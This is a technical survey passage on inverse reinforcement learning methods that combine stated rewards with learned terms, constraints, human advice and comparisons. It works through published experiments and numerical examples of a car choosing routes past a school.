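A demonstrated action contributes inequalities of the form q(s,a*) ≥ q(s,a). Someone who says that one action is better than another in a given state supplies an inequality of the same form without having to act. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, built an IRL method on this. Their expert can rank actions in a state, rank states by their long-run value, or rank the immediate rewards of states. With advice about actions, the program is to

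maximise −‖R‖₁ + λ_demo Σᵢ ξᵢ + λ_advice Σⱼ ζⱼ

subject to q(i,a*) − q(i,a) ≥ ξᵢ for every state i and every other action a,

q(j,preferred) − q(j,avoided) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ and ζⱼ ≥ 0 for each piece of advice j, and |R(i)| ≤ R_max.

ξ and ζ are margins that the program tries to enlarge. ζ must stay non-negative, but ξ may become negative, which means that the learner treats a demonstrated action as a mistake. The method favours the expert over the demonstrator, although Kunapuli and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between the two. With δ = 0, the setting for all four test tasks, contrary demonstrations can make a preferred and an avoided option rank equally but cannot reverse their order.

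The definition of q assumes that the agent follows the demonstrator after the first action. "Turn left here" then means that turning left is best if a possibly clumsy driver takes over afterwards, but an adviser may well have meant that it is best if the agent then drives properly.

The demonstrators were programs, and the researchers wrote the advice. In their opening illustration, a demonstrator moves at random on a 10 by 10 grid. Random moves carry no information about the goal, so IRL without advice can learn only a reward of zero everywhere. Nine pieces of advice, each to prefer a diagonal move in one square, were enough to produce a sensible reward. This illustration therefore tests only the advice. The main experiments combined advice with demonstrations.

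| Task | States | Pieces of action advice | Pieces of state advice | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World, a grid with pits | 25 | 8 | 2 | Reaching the goal |
| Sailing between waypoints | 51 | 23 | 3 | Reaching the finish |
| Traffic signals | 256 | 45 | 2 | Short waiting times |
| Highway driving | 400 | 37 | 2 | Distance driven |

Advice improved performance in every task. In Wumpus World, agents given only demonstrations never reached the goal more than half the time, while those also given advice came close to optimal. In the sailing task, agents without advice eventually learned to finish reliably but needed more demonstrations. Kunapuli and colleagues show the reduction in demonstrations as learning curves and do not give an overall ratio. Part of the reduction reflects how much information the advice contained. One piece of state advice can cover many states.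 The two pieces used in Wumpus World nearly describe the task, since they ranked the goal above everything else and the pits below everything else.

When the researchers made the demonstrator act at random 15% or 30% of the time, IRL without advice performed much worse. They also paired perfect demonstrations with advice in which 10% of the states were missing or wrong. Missing states did little harm because the demonstrations filled the gaps, but wrong ones did more, as one would expect from a method in which demonstrations cannot override advice.

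The strongest argument for combining a stated objective with demonstrations is that there are states the demonstrator never visits. A competent driver, for example, stays away from the edge of a cliff and so never shows what to do there. In two of their tasks, Kunapuli and colleagues gave advice only for unvisited states and found a significant improvement over agents that had to guess.

### When one objective comes first

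In a weighted sum, enough of one objective can outweigh any amount of another. People often state an order of priority instead, such as safety first and speed second. In a lexicographic order, the second objective matters only when two options tie on the first. Exact ties are rare, so a practical version treats small differences as ties.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn such an order from choices between pairs of options. The chance that option x clearly beats option y on objective i is

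Pᵢ(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ[rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ])),

where εᵢ is the difference that starts to count and αᵢ measures consistency. If neither option clearly beats the other, they tie on objective i and the comparison moves on to the next. The total probability of choosing x over y is therefore

Σᵢ Pᵢ(x beats y) × Πⱼ Pⱼ(tie), where j runs over the objectives ranked above i.

The method, called LORI, fits the rewards, the thresholds and the order together.

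In the simulated cancer treatment, the first aim is to keep the average white blood cell count above 5, and the second is to shrink the tumour. Programs simulated both the clinicians and the experts who compared treatments. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4% of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward fitted to the same data. The simulated experts preferred treatment plans based on LORI's rewards to the clinicians' plans 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for plans based on the single reward and 75.1% for the best possible plan.

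Hüyük and colleagues also studied real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 donated livers, giving about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who received an organ and another who was waiting. The reward inferred by LORI ranked the patient's need first and the expected benefit second. Once one patient's need exceeded another's by more than about 65 days of expected survival, no difference in benefit could compensate. Under the single reward, about 104 extra days of benefit would outweigh the same difference in need. LORI's ranking matches the American procedure, in which the sickest patients are offered organs first and clinicians can then decline an offer that would bring their patient too little benefit. The comparisons therefore reflect the combined effect of the procedure and the clinicians' decisions, which may differ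 from what any one clinician values.

Here the order came from the data. If a person has already stated the most important objective, a designer can fix it and learn only what should come second. The agent then chooses the policy that

maximises V_learned(π) subject to V_stated(π) ≥ V*_stated − η,

where V*_stated is the best achievable value of the stated objective and η is the slack, the amount of it that the person is willing to give up.

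With time as the town's stated objective, the school route has a value of −1.90 and the detour −3.44. A slack of 2 permits both routes. The learned objective only has to rank the detour higher, so school penalties of 2 and 50 lead to the same trip. This removes the need to estimate the penalty, for which the demonstrations set no maximum. The slack also limits the loss of stated reward to 2 units if the learned objective is wrong. If roadworks lengthen the detour to ten moves, its value falls to −6.51, outside the slack, and the car drives past the school however harmful that is. The person has to specify the slack with such days in mind, because ordinary trips show only that the driver will give up at least 1.54.

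### Rules for behaviour while the reward is fitted

A person can also state a rule, such as "keep out of the school street", and leave the reward to be learned from demonstrations. Constraint inference is the reverse problem, in which the cost is known and the rule must be learned, as in Papadimitriou and Li (2023), *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*.

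A known rule changes what a learner can infer from a demonstration. If the driver was free to choose, the detour shows that w₂ is at most 1.71w₁. If a law closed the street to the driver, the same detour shows only that w₁ ≤ 0, since the driver took the quickest permitted route. The school weight could then be anything, even positive. A learner that knows about the law gets less information about the reward, but it avoids wrongly attributing the detour to the driver's own preferences.

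The same thing happens with a limit on accumulated cost. By linear-programming duality, a demonstrator who maximises R while keeping a cost c within its budget also maximises R − κc without any budget, for some κ ≥ 0. An observer therefore cannot use behaviour under the limit to separate the demonstrator's own dislike of c from the effect of the limit.

Rules about the order of events can be written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the car might have to collect a passenger from the top-left block before it reaches the airport. The car's current block is not enough to check this rule, because the rule depends on where the car has been. The usual solution is to add memory to the state. One bit records whether the car has visited the top-left block, so the town has 12 states instead of six, and the rule forbids entering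 the airport while the bit is 0. IRL can then run on the larger process, considering only policies that satisfy the rule with a stated probability. A reward for being in the top-left block would be a poor substitute for the rule, because the car could collect it again on every return.

#### Copying a demonstrator who breaks the rule

If the demonstrator did not follow the rule, the learner cannot copy the demonstrations exactly. One option is to copy them as closely as the rule allows. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, describe a learner that

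minimises ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖ subject to the rule,

where μ again stands for the feature expectations. In their example, an agent on a grid earns 1.0 for each star it collects and 0.9 for each plus. The demonstrator goes to the nearest star and stays there. The learner has to keep away from certain green objects, so it chooses the permitted policy whose totals are closest to the demonstrator's. Another permitted policy would earn more.

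The closest imitation does badly because the demonstrator collected no pluses, so every plus the learner collects counts as a mismatch. Learning a reward first would not necessarily help, because someone who always collects stars does not reveal whether a plus is worth 0.9 or nothing. Stating the ratio between the values of a plus and a star would let the learner see that pluses are a good substitute.

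Tschiatschek and colleagues also allow the learner to violate the rule, but penalise each unit of violation by C. The resulting behaviour is noisily optimal for a reward that includes a penalty β on the forbidden feature. β lies between 0 and C, and equals C whenever the learner breaks the limit. A soft rule is therefore a penalty capped at C, and the learner will break it if obeying it would require a larger penalty. The paper is mainly about how a teacher who knows the learner's rules can choose better demonstrations, and its demonstrators were programs.

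#### Inverse Q-learning with a known rule

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, infer a reward from unrestricted behaviour and then find the best policy for that reward under the rule. They use the noisily rational model with the action's long-run value Q(s,a) in the exponent, so the difference in value between two actions in the same state equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For example, if a driver leaves home by the upper street on three days out of four and towards the school on the other, the model values the upper street log 3, or about 1.1, more than the move towards the school.

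1. Estimate π(a|s), the share of visits to state s in which the demonstrator chose action a.
2. For each action, estimate F(s,a) = γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)], the value of everything that follows it apart from its immediate reward.
3. Calculate η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − F(s,a).
4. Set the reward r(s,a) to η(s,a) plus the average of r(s,b) − η(s,b) over the other actions b.
5. Update the ordinary value, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + F(s,a).
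6. Update a second value under the rule, Q_C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[max Q_C(s′,a′)], where the maximum includes only the actions a′ that the rule permits in s′.
7. Repeat until the estimates settle, then always take the permitted action with the highest Q_C.

For large problems, neural networks estimate these quantities. The method solves the decision process once, whereas maximum entropy IRL solves it again after every change to the reward. On a benchmark with a 32 by 32 grid, the version given a model of how actions change the state took under two minutes, while maximum entropy IRL took about eight hours.

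Step 4 cannot recover a unique reward because it leaves one number free in every state, like ν in the family of rewards that fit a noisy policy. This ambiguity is harmless here because the terms in ν cancel along a trip, except for the one at the start, and so change the total of every permitted trip by the same amount. The best trip therefore stays the same. This would no longer hold if the car's actions had different effects from the demonstrator's.

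Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on lane changes in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to drive smoothly at a desired speed, with no obligation to keep right. The learner received recordings of this program's driving and a rule, modelled on German traffic law, that a car must move right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds. The researchers compare the task to adapting an American driving style to a German highway. They ran the learner five times and tested each run on 260 traffic scenarios with 30 to 90 vehicles.

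The learner never broke the rule, which was almost guaranteed because the car could choose only among permitted actions. It drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator, which is better evidence that the learned reward still worked under a rule the demonstrator had not followed. About 1,000 recorded steps, or half an hour of simulated driving, were enough for good performance.

A comparison program given the true reward, the same rule and the same amount of training did much worse. Kalweit and colleagues suggest that the learned reward speeds up training because it already contains information about long-run consequences. Because an agent can learn faster from an inferred reward than from the correct one, good driving after a fixed amount of training is weak evidence that the inferred reward describes what the demonstrator wanted.

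## Adding a learned term to the stated reward

A designer can also have the agent learn a hidden term that is added to the stated reward. If a person acts on both terms at once, their behaviour in tasks with different stated rewards can show how large the hidden term is.

### The same person in many tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), study an agent that works for one person through a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward R, such as points for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre. The person also has a lasting reward θ*, which covers things like courtesy to other road users, health, money and the law, and which they cannot simply tell the agent. In every task, the person behaves optimally for

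Y = θ* + R.

R is the stated reward, which changes from task to task, and θ* represents the unstated preferences, so this is a form of goal completion. A car that optimises R alone might park neatly but box in its neighbours.

Those changes supply information that repeated recordings of one task cannot. In the six-block town, ordinary trips around the school show that the driver's penalty for the school street is at least 1.71, but they set no upper limit. If the passenger is late and each turn reduces the reward by 1.5 instead of 1, a driver with a penalty of 2 goes past the school, because that route reduces the total reward by 4.65 and the detour reduces it by 5.16. Together, the two trips show that the penalty is between 1.71 and 2.57. Armstrong's suggestion of recording rocket pilots on urgent deliveries works the same way.

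A known R also fixes the scale of the hidden reward. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without a task reward, no experiment can distinguish a person's reward from a copy with every value doubled, or with the same number added to every state. With task rewards, only the added number remains unknown, and it never affects a choice. For example, two drivers who dislike the school street by 0.2 and 0.4 behave alike until someone offers them 0.3 to enter it, which only the first driver accepts.

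### Binary search for a hidden reward

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ* quickly. Amin and colleagues use an environment with one reference state that has zero reward and no exit. In every other state, the person either stays for good or moves to the reference state. Staying in state s earns θ*(s) + R(s) on every turn, so the person stays if this sum is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration shows whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s), so the agent can choose R(s) to halve the range of values θ*(s) could still have.

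Here is the search for a state with θ*(s) = −0.37, when the agent knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1.

| Task | R(s) | θ*(s) + R(s) | What the person does | Remaining range for θ*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.37 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | Stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.12 | Leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.005 | Stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |

The midpoint of the last range is −0.3125, which is within 0.06 of the true value. After n tasks the error is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. The agent needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ* within ε. This number does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration advances the search in every state at once, with a separate R(s) for each. A demonstration in a world of a thousand states therefore has to record a thousand choices.

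Few designers can change the environment to suit a search, and Amin and colleagues also consider the case where the environment is fixed and the agent can choose only R. The agent can then learn only about things that the person's choices affect. If every route to the airport passed the school exactly once, no choice of R would reveal how much the driver minded passing it. The accuracy of the result depends on how much the available policies differ from one another in every feature.

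In Amin and Singh's earlier work, by contrast, the learner changes the environment and there is no task reward. They simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They then had the learner choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and found this effective.

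### When tasks arrive from outside

An assistant usually can't choose which tasks it gets or in what order. In this setting, the agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy is more than ε worse than the best one. The aim is to limit the number of these mistakes.

Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of possible values for θ*, enclosed in an ellipsoid, and acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were correct. Write x for the average discounted time that the agent's policy spends in each state, and x* for the same totals under the person's policy. A mistake supplies two inequalities. The person's policy is better under the true reward, so (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The agent thought its own policy was at least as good, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second from the first removes R:

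(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

This places θ* on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

With only one unknown, the ellipsoid is an interval. In the same state, where θ*(s) = −0.37, suppose the agent's interval runs from −1 to 1, so its guess is the midpoint, 0. If a task arrives with R(s) = 0.2, the agent adds this to its guess and stays. The person would have left, since −0.37 + 0.2 is negative, so the agent discards every value above 0 and its new guess is −0.5. If the same task arrives again, the agent correctly leaves. The person doesn't need to correct it, and its interval stays the same.

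In higher dimensions, the new ellipsoid includes some of the discarded half, so the volume shrinks more slowly. With d unknowns, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume also has a minimum, because the agent never discards a reward that is within ε/2 of θ* in every state. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed

2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). When the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, however many states there are.

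Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, an opponent runs the binary search against the agent, asking about one state per task. The opponent sets R so that the agent's remaining range for θ* + R is centred on zero, and the agent can only guess. The agent gets about half of the d states wrong in each round, and it takes about log(1/ε) rounds to use up the range. This lower bound is far below the algorithm's guarantee. With six states, one of them fixed as the reference, and ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows about 270 mistakes, while the lower bound from the detailed count in the appendix to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is only two or three on average.

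A limit on the number of mistakes does not guarantee that the agent will find θ*. If similar tasks keep arriving, the agent may behave well for years with a poor estimate and then err on a different kind of task. The centre is guaranteed to be within ε of θ* only when no possible task could produce another mistake.

People usually demonstrate one trip at a time instead of a whole policy. In this case, the person takes over from the state where the agent went wrong, since a new trip from the start might never reach that state. Single trips also vary by chance, so the agent averages a batch of corrections before it discards anything. This raises the limit on the number of mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

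These theorems assume that the person acts optimally for θ* + R, that θ* never changes, and that the agent knows both R and the effects of every action. They also assume that the person notices every policy that falls more than ε short of optimal. Amin and colleagues ran no experiments with people or in simulation.

The assumption about R matters most for goal completion, because people's stated objectives are often slightly wrong. If a designer overstates R by 0.2 in every task, the binary search settles near −0.57 instead of −0.37. The agent still behaves correctly, because the error in the learned term cancels the error in R. But if the overstatement varies between tasks, the errors no longer cancel, and a correction can make the agent discard the half of the search interval that contains θ*.

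### Learning from what people left behind

Repeated demonstrations take a person's time. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) instead use evidence already present when a robot arrives. In their example, Alice asks her robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

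The robot observes only one state, s₀, and does not know what Alice did to produce it. For any candidate reward θ, it adds up the probability of every past that could have ended in s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ).

Each term comes from the noisily rational model. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, and a prior keeps the weights from growing too large. At each step, it computes how ordinary IRL would adjust θ for each possible past, then averages these adjustments so that more probable pasts count more. Shah and colleagues call the method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP.

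A single state can be strong evidence of what a person cares about. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short paths, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance that it survived all ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. If she cared enough to choose the safe path nine times out of ten, the chance is 35%. An intact vase is therefore more than 350 times as likely if she cared. It would be no evidence either way if it stood in a corner that Alice never had reason to pass.

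RLSP produces a reward for Alice, θ_Alice. The robot then adds the stated reward, which Shah and colleagues write as θ_spec, and plans with

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec.

The number λ sets how much the stated reward counts.

#### Tests on small grids

Shah and colleagues built several small grid environments in which the stated reward leaves something out. They gave the robot the rules of the environment, a list of relevant features and, in the main comparison, Alice's starting point. They compared RLSP with three alternatives: following the stated reward alone, adding a penalty for any change in the features of s₀, and adding a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

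| Environment | Stated reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Room with a vase and a toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
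| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Room with a far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second room, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The penalty for changed features makes the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP learns to avoid breaking the train, but it puts no weight on the train's position because the position doesn't help to explain s₀.

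The apple environment has no stated reward. The robot sees two apples in a basket that used to be empty, infers that Alice wants apples picked, and picks more. In the battery environments, the train stops unless someone replaces its battery. One of the two spare batteries is missing and the train is still running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers, wrongly but without harm in this environment, that she dislikes having batteries around, because the evidence is nearly the same whether she used a battery or wanted to get rid of it.

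RLSP fails when the vase is far from any path Alice would have taken. The robot would then expect the vase to be intact whether or not she cared about it, so it gives breakage a weight close to zero and walks through the vase. The robot does better if it does not know where Alice started, because it then also considers pasts in which she began at the purple door and had to walk around the vase. It therefore learns to avoid the vase.

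The method also requires knowing how long Alice has been acting. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many purposes. If it assumes too long a time, it still infers well what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, if she picked two apples and the robot wrongly assumed she had a hundred turns, it would conclude that she cared little about apples.

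Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method that used a trade-off, so the table shows what each method can achieve with a well-chosen balance. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose λ this way.

Some preferences leave no such trace. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. A messy room also does not show that its owner likes mess.

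#### Simulated bodies

Summing over every possible past is practical only in a small world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead samples likely pasts by running a simulation backwards. Its method, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state. It then adjusts the reward weights until the features along these backward simulations match those along forward simulations under the current reward. Another neural network learns the features by compressing and reconstructing states.

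The researchers trained policies on a known reward in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave Deep RLSP a few states from those policies. They compared it with a much simpler method, which rewards any state whose features resemble the average features of the example states, and with GAIL, an imitation method that also uses the actions. These are the average scores with ten example states.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Average of features | GAIL |
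|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper moving forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Averaging features did as well as simulating the past on the hopper and much better when the cheetah ran backwards. A single snapshot of a running cheetah includes its joint speeds, so it shows most of what the task requires. Simulation was more useful for less obvious skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over, and neither of the simpler feature-based methods did nearly as well.

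When a fall ended the episode, Deep RLSP scored 47 on the hopper, compared with 813 for GAIL, because it hopped and fell while GAIL mostly stood still. Lindner and colleagues found the backward networks hard to train. The MuJoCo tests also use a reward inferred from states alone, without a stated one, so they do not test the combination that the vase robot depends on.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons

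Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with an imperfect reward r₀ and learn a correction from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches two short clips of a robot and chooses the better one. The method assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(total reward of A) / [exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)],

where the reward for each step is r₀(s,a) + r′(s,a,r₀). A neural network learns r′, the residual, while r₀ stays fixed. The residual always lies between −1 and 1.

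The researchers tried three kinds of starting reward: a simple formula, such as the negative distance from the robot's hand to an object; a program that the language model GPT-5 wrote from the simulator's source code; and a reward learned by IRL from demonstrations, typically 50. The third reverses Armstrong's order, since demonstrations supply the fixed term and direct feedback supplies the rest.

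In the main experiments, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. Across simulated manipulation tasks, robots given any of the three starting rewards learned faster than robots trained with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons. In two of these tasks, robots trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The starting reward also helped when some comparisons were wrong. In a button-pressing task with 10% of the comparisons wrong, the formula version succeeded 98.8% of the time and the comparison-only baseline 16%. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46% and 2.3%.

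Adding a learned correction to the original reward worked better than retraining that reward. In the button task, the original reward was a network trained on demonstrations. When the same network was trained further on comparisons, success stalled at 20%, and the network almost stopped changing as soon as the training objective switched. Keeping the network fixed and learning a separate correction gave 100% success.

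Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm without further training. After 600,000 simulated steps, the arm picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of trials with the residual method and in none with PEBBLE. In a pushing task, the success rates were 70% and 50%. The comparisons again came from the true reward. In a simulated window-opening task, five volunteers gave 400 comparisons, and the residual method again learned faster. The volunteers could use each clip's total reward, shown on the screen, as a tiebreaker, but that total would not be available in a task whose true reward nobody has written down.

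#### When the starting reward is wrong

GPT-5's reward for a walking robot looks reasonable but gives too much credit for standing still. It adds points for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stands still at full height earns half of the maximum reward. The true reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, and standing still earns at most a sixth of the maximum. The learned correction therefore has to cancel part of the stated reward before the robot can learn to walk. In the walking tasks, learning was slower when it started from GPT-5's reward than when it started from a simple penalty for leaning over.

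The researchers also reversed the sign of a useful starting reward, so that it penalised progress. The robot still learned to press the button every time. The residual network receives the starting reward, r₀, as an input, and it learned from comparisons that lower values of r₀ went with better behaviour, so it could correct for the reversed sign. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed reward than with no starting reward.

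This recovery depends on scale, because the residual lies between −1 and 1 and so can change the difference in reward between two actions by at most 2 per step. If r₀ favours the wrong action by more than that, no number of comparisons can reverse the order. Cao and colleagues guard against this by scaling down starting rewards that vary too widely, although none of the rewards in their experiments needed it.

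### Learning the correction from demonstrations

To learn a correction from demonstrations instead, a designer can put the sum into the noisily rational model and choose

g that maximises Σᵢ log P(pathᵢ | R_stated + g) − κ‖g‖²,

where κ sets how strongly the method favours small corrections. Suppose a driver in the town takes the detour 73% of the time, and the stated reward is −1 per turn. Without discounting, the stated reward alone predicts that the driver takes the detour only 12% of the time. The learner therefore lowers the weight on the school street, and with κ = 0 it stops at −3, where the prediction matches. If the stated reward had already explained the trips, g would have stayed at zero.

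Two robotics papers use interventions, in which people take over a robot's controls, to learn corrections to the robot's actions rather than its reward. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses interventions to learn when the robot needs help and in which directions people correct its actions. In tasks with a tray, a marker and a cup, two or three directions captured at least 96% of the squared size of people's corrections. The robot then uses an ordinary task reward to learn how far to move in those directions. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses interventions more directly, to identify corrective actions in states where the original controller fails.

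Correcting actions avoids inferring a reward and is sensible for a robot that repeats one task. It helps less with a new task. A nudge away from a cup does not show whether the person was protecting the cup or clearing a path to something behind it, and the two goals would call for different actions if the cup moved.

### Counting the same preference twice

Amin and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, include the stated reward while fitting the learned term, so the learned term only has to account for what the stated reward leaves out. Shah and colleagues instead infer a whole reward for Alice and then add the stated reward, so a preference that appears in both can be counted twice.

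Suppose a driver's weights are −1 per turn and −3 for the school street, and IRL recovers both from a variety of trips. The detour takes four turns and the school route takes two. If a designer then adds λ times the stated reward of −1 per turn, the totals without discounting are −4 − 4λ for the detour and −5 − 2λ for the school route. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the car drives past the school. The learned reward alone ranks the detour higher, as the driver did, but the sum weights time too heavily because both terms penalize it. Fitting only the school-street weight, with the penalty of −1 per turn already in place, gives −3 and preserves the driver's preference.

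Shah and colleagues cannot simply switch to that approach. It assumes the person was pursuing the stated objective while producing the evidence, but Alice arranged her room before she thought of sending a robot to the purple door. Her reward also includes errands, such as walking to the black door, that the robot has no reason to repeat. They suggest splitting θ_Alice into a task part and a frame part (what she wants to stay unchanged), and adding only the frame to the stated reward. One way to find the split would be to observe several people with different errands and keep what they have in common. They did not test this.

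### Where the balance comes from

A designer who adds two separately obtained rewards must also choose their relative weight, λ, because the rewards don't determine it. Under the noisily rational model, a driver who takes the detour 73% of the time appears to prefer it by 1 unit, and one who takes it 88% of the time appears to prefer it by 2. The second driver may care more about the school, or may just be less distracted. If the designer adds each driver's learned reward to the same stated reward with the same λ, the second driver's preference gets twice the weight even if the only difference is attention.

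Shah and colleagues compared addition with an alternative that has no explicit λ. They centred the prior for θ_Alice on the stated reward and used RLSP's output as the final reward. The designer still has to choose the width of the prior, which controls how far the result can move from the stated reward. The two approaches performed about equally well on the grids, with slight evidence that addition was more robust to the choice. The centred prior also assumes that θ_Alice is probably close to the stated reward, which is doubtful. People usually ask a robot to change something, so their request should differ predictably from the preferences that produced the present state.

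*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) calls adding the two rewards a "simple heuristic" and says that the robot should ideally notice when they conflict and ask Alice what to do. Repeated IRL can instead learn how to weight the two from behaviour. If the same person works under stated rewards of different known sizes, the point where their choices switch shows the size of the hidden preference in units of the stated reward. For the driver with a penalty of 2, the switch comes when each turn reduces the reward by about 1.17.

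Any finite λ also makes the penalty for breaking the vase finite, so if lateness reduces the robot's reward, the robot will break the vase to avoid a long enough detour.

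## Inferring what is forbidden when the stated reward is given

A designer who never wants the vase broken can have the robot learn a prohibition instead of a penalty. Constraint inference does this by assuming that when demonstrators pass up stated reward, an unstated prohibition ruled out the route that would have earned more of it.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives, and the lower bridge is the shorter route. In the real world, a lion on the lower bridge attacks anyone who tries to cross. The agent's training simulator has no lion, so the agent learns to use the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. By comparing the expert's route with the stated reward, the agent can infer that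 it should avoid the lower bridge without learning about the lion.

This is Armstrong's airport car example with the stronger assumption that whatever the passenger left unsaid is a prohibition. The assumption narrows the search but makes the result depend heavily on the stated reward. If the expert chooses the upper bridge for its view and the stated reward omits the view, the agent will ban the other bridge even though it is safe.

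### Choosing bans one at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They apply the noisily rational model to whole paths, with the stated reward R in the exponent. If C is a set of forbidden states, actions or features, then

P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C) if the path avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise.

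Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C permits. The stated reward fixes the numerator of each path's probability, so a ban can make the recorded trips more probable only by removing other paths from Z(C). A ban that removes a path a demonstrator took would give the recordings zero probability. Among the remaining bans, the best single one removes the paths with the largest total probability under the stated reward.

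Suppose a larger town has five routes to the airport, and the stated reward is −1 per turn. Of ten recorded trips, seven follow the main road and three follow the ring road.

| Route | Turns | Recorded trips | Predicted share, no bans | School street banned | Estate banned too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 2 | 0 | 64.1% | – | – |
| Private estate | 3 | 0 | 23.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Main road | 4 | 7 | 8.7% | 24.2% | 70.5% |
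| Ring road | 5 | 3 | 3.2% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Harbour road | 7 | 0 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The algorithm bans the school street first because that removes 64.1% of the predicted trips. It then recalculates the shares and bans the private estate. Together, the two bans make each recorded trip about eight times as probable, and the set of ten trips more than a billion times as probable.

Adding bans one at a time avoids testing the exponentially many possible combinations. Scobee and Sastry prove that, after any number of steps, the chosen bans remove at least 63% as much predicted probability as the best set of the same size.

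Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would go on to ban the harbour road, and eventually every state and action missing from the recordings, because each such ban raises the likelihood a little. Scobee and Sastry stop when a new ban barely reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted shares of trips on each path. The divergence is Σ p log(p/q), where p is a path's recorded share and q its predicted share. A ban that removes a share m of the predicted trips lowers it by −log(1 − m). In the example, the reductions are 1.02 for the school street, 1.07 for the estate and 0.04 for the harbour road, so their threshold of 0.1 leaves the harbour road open. With that threshold, the algorithm skips any ban that would remove less than about 9.5% of predicted trips.

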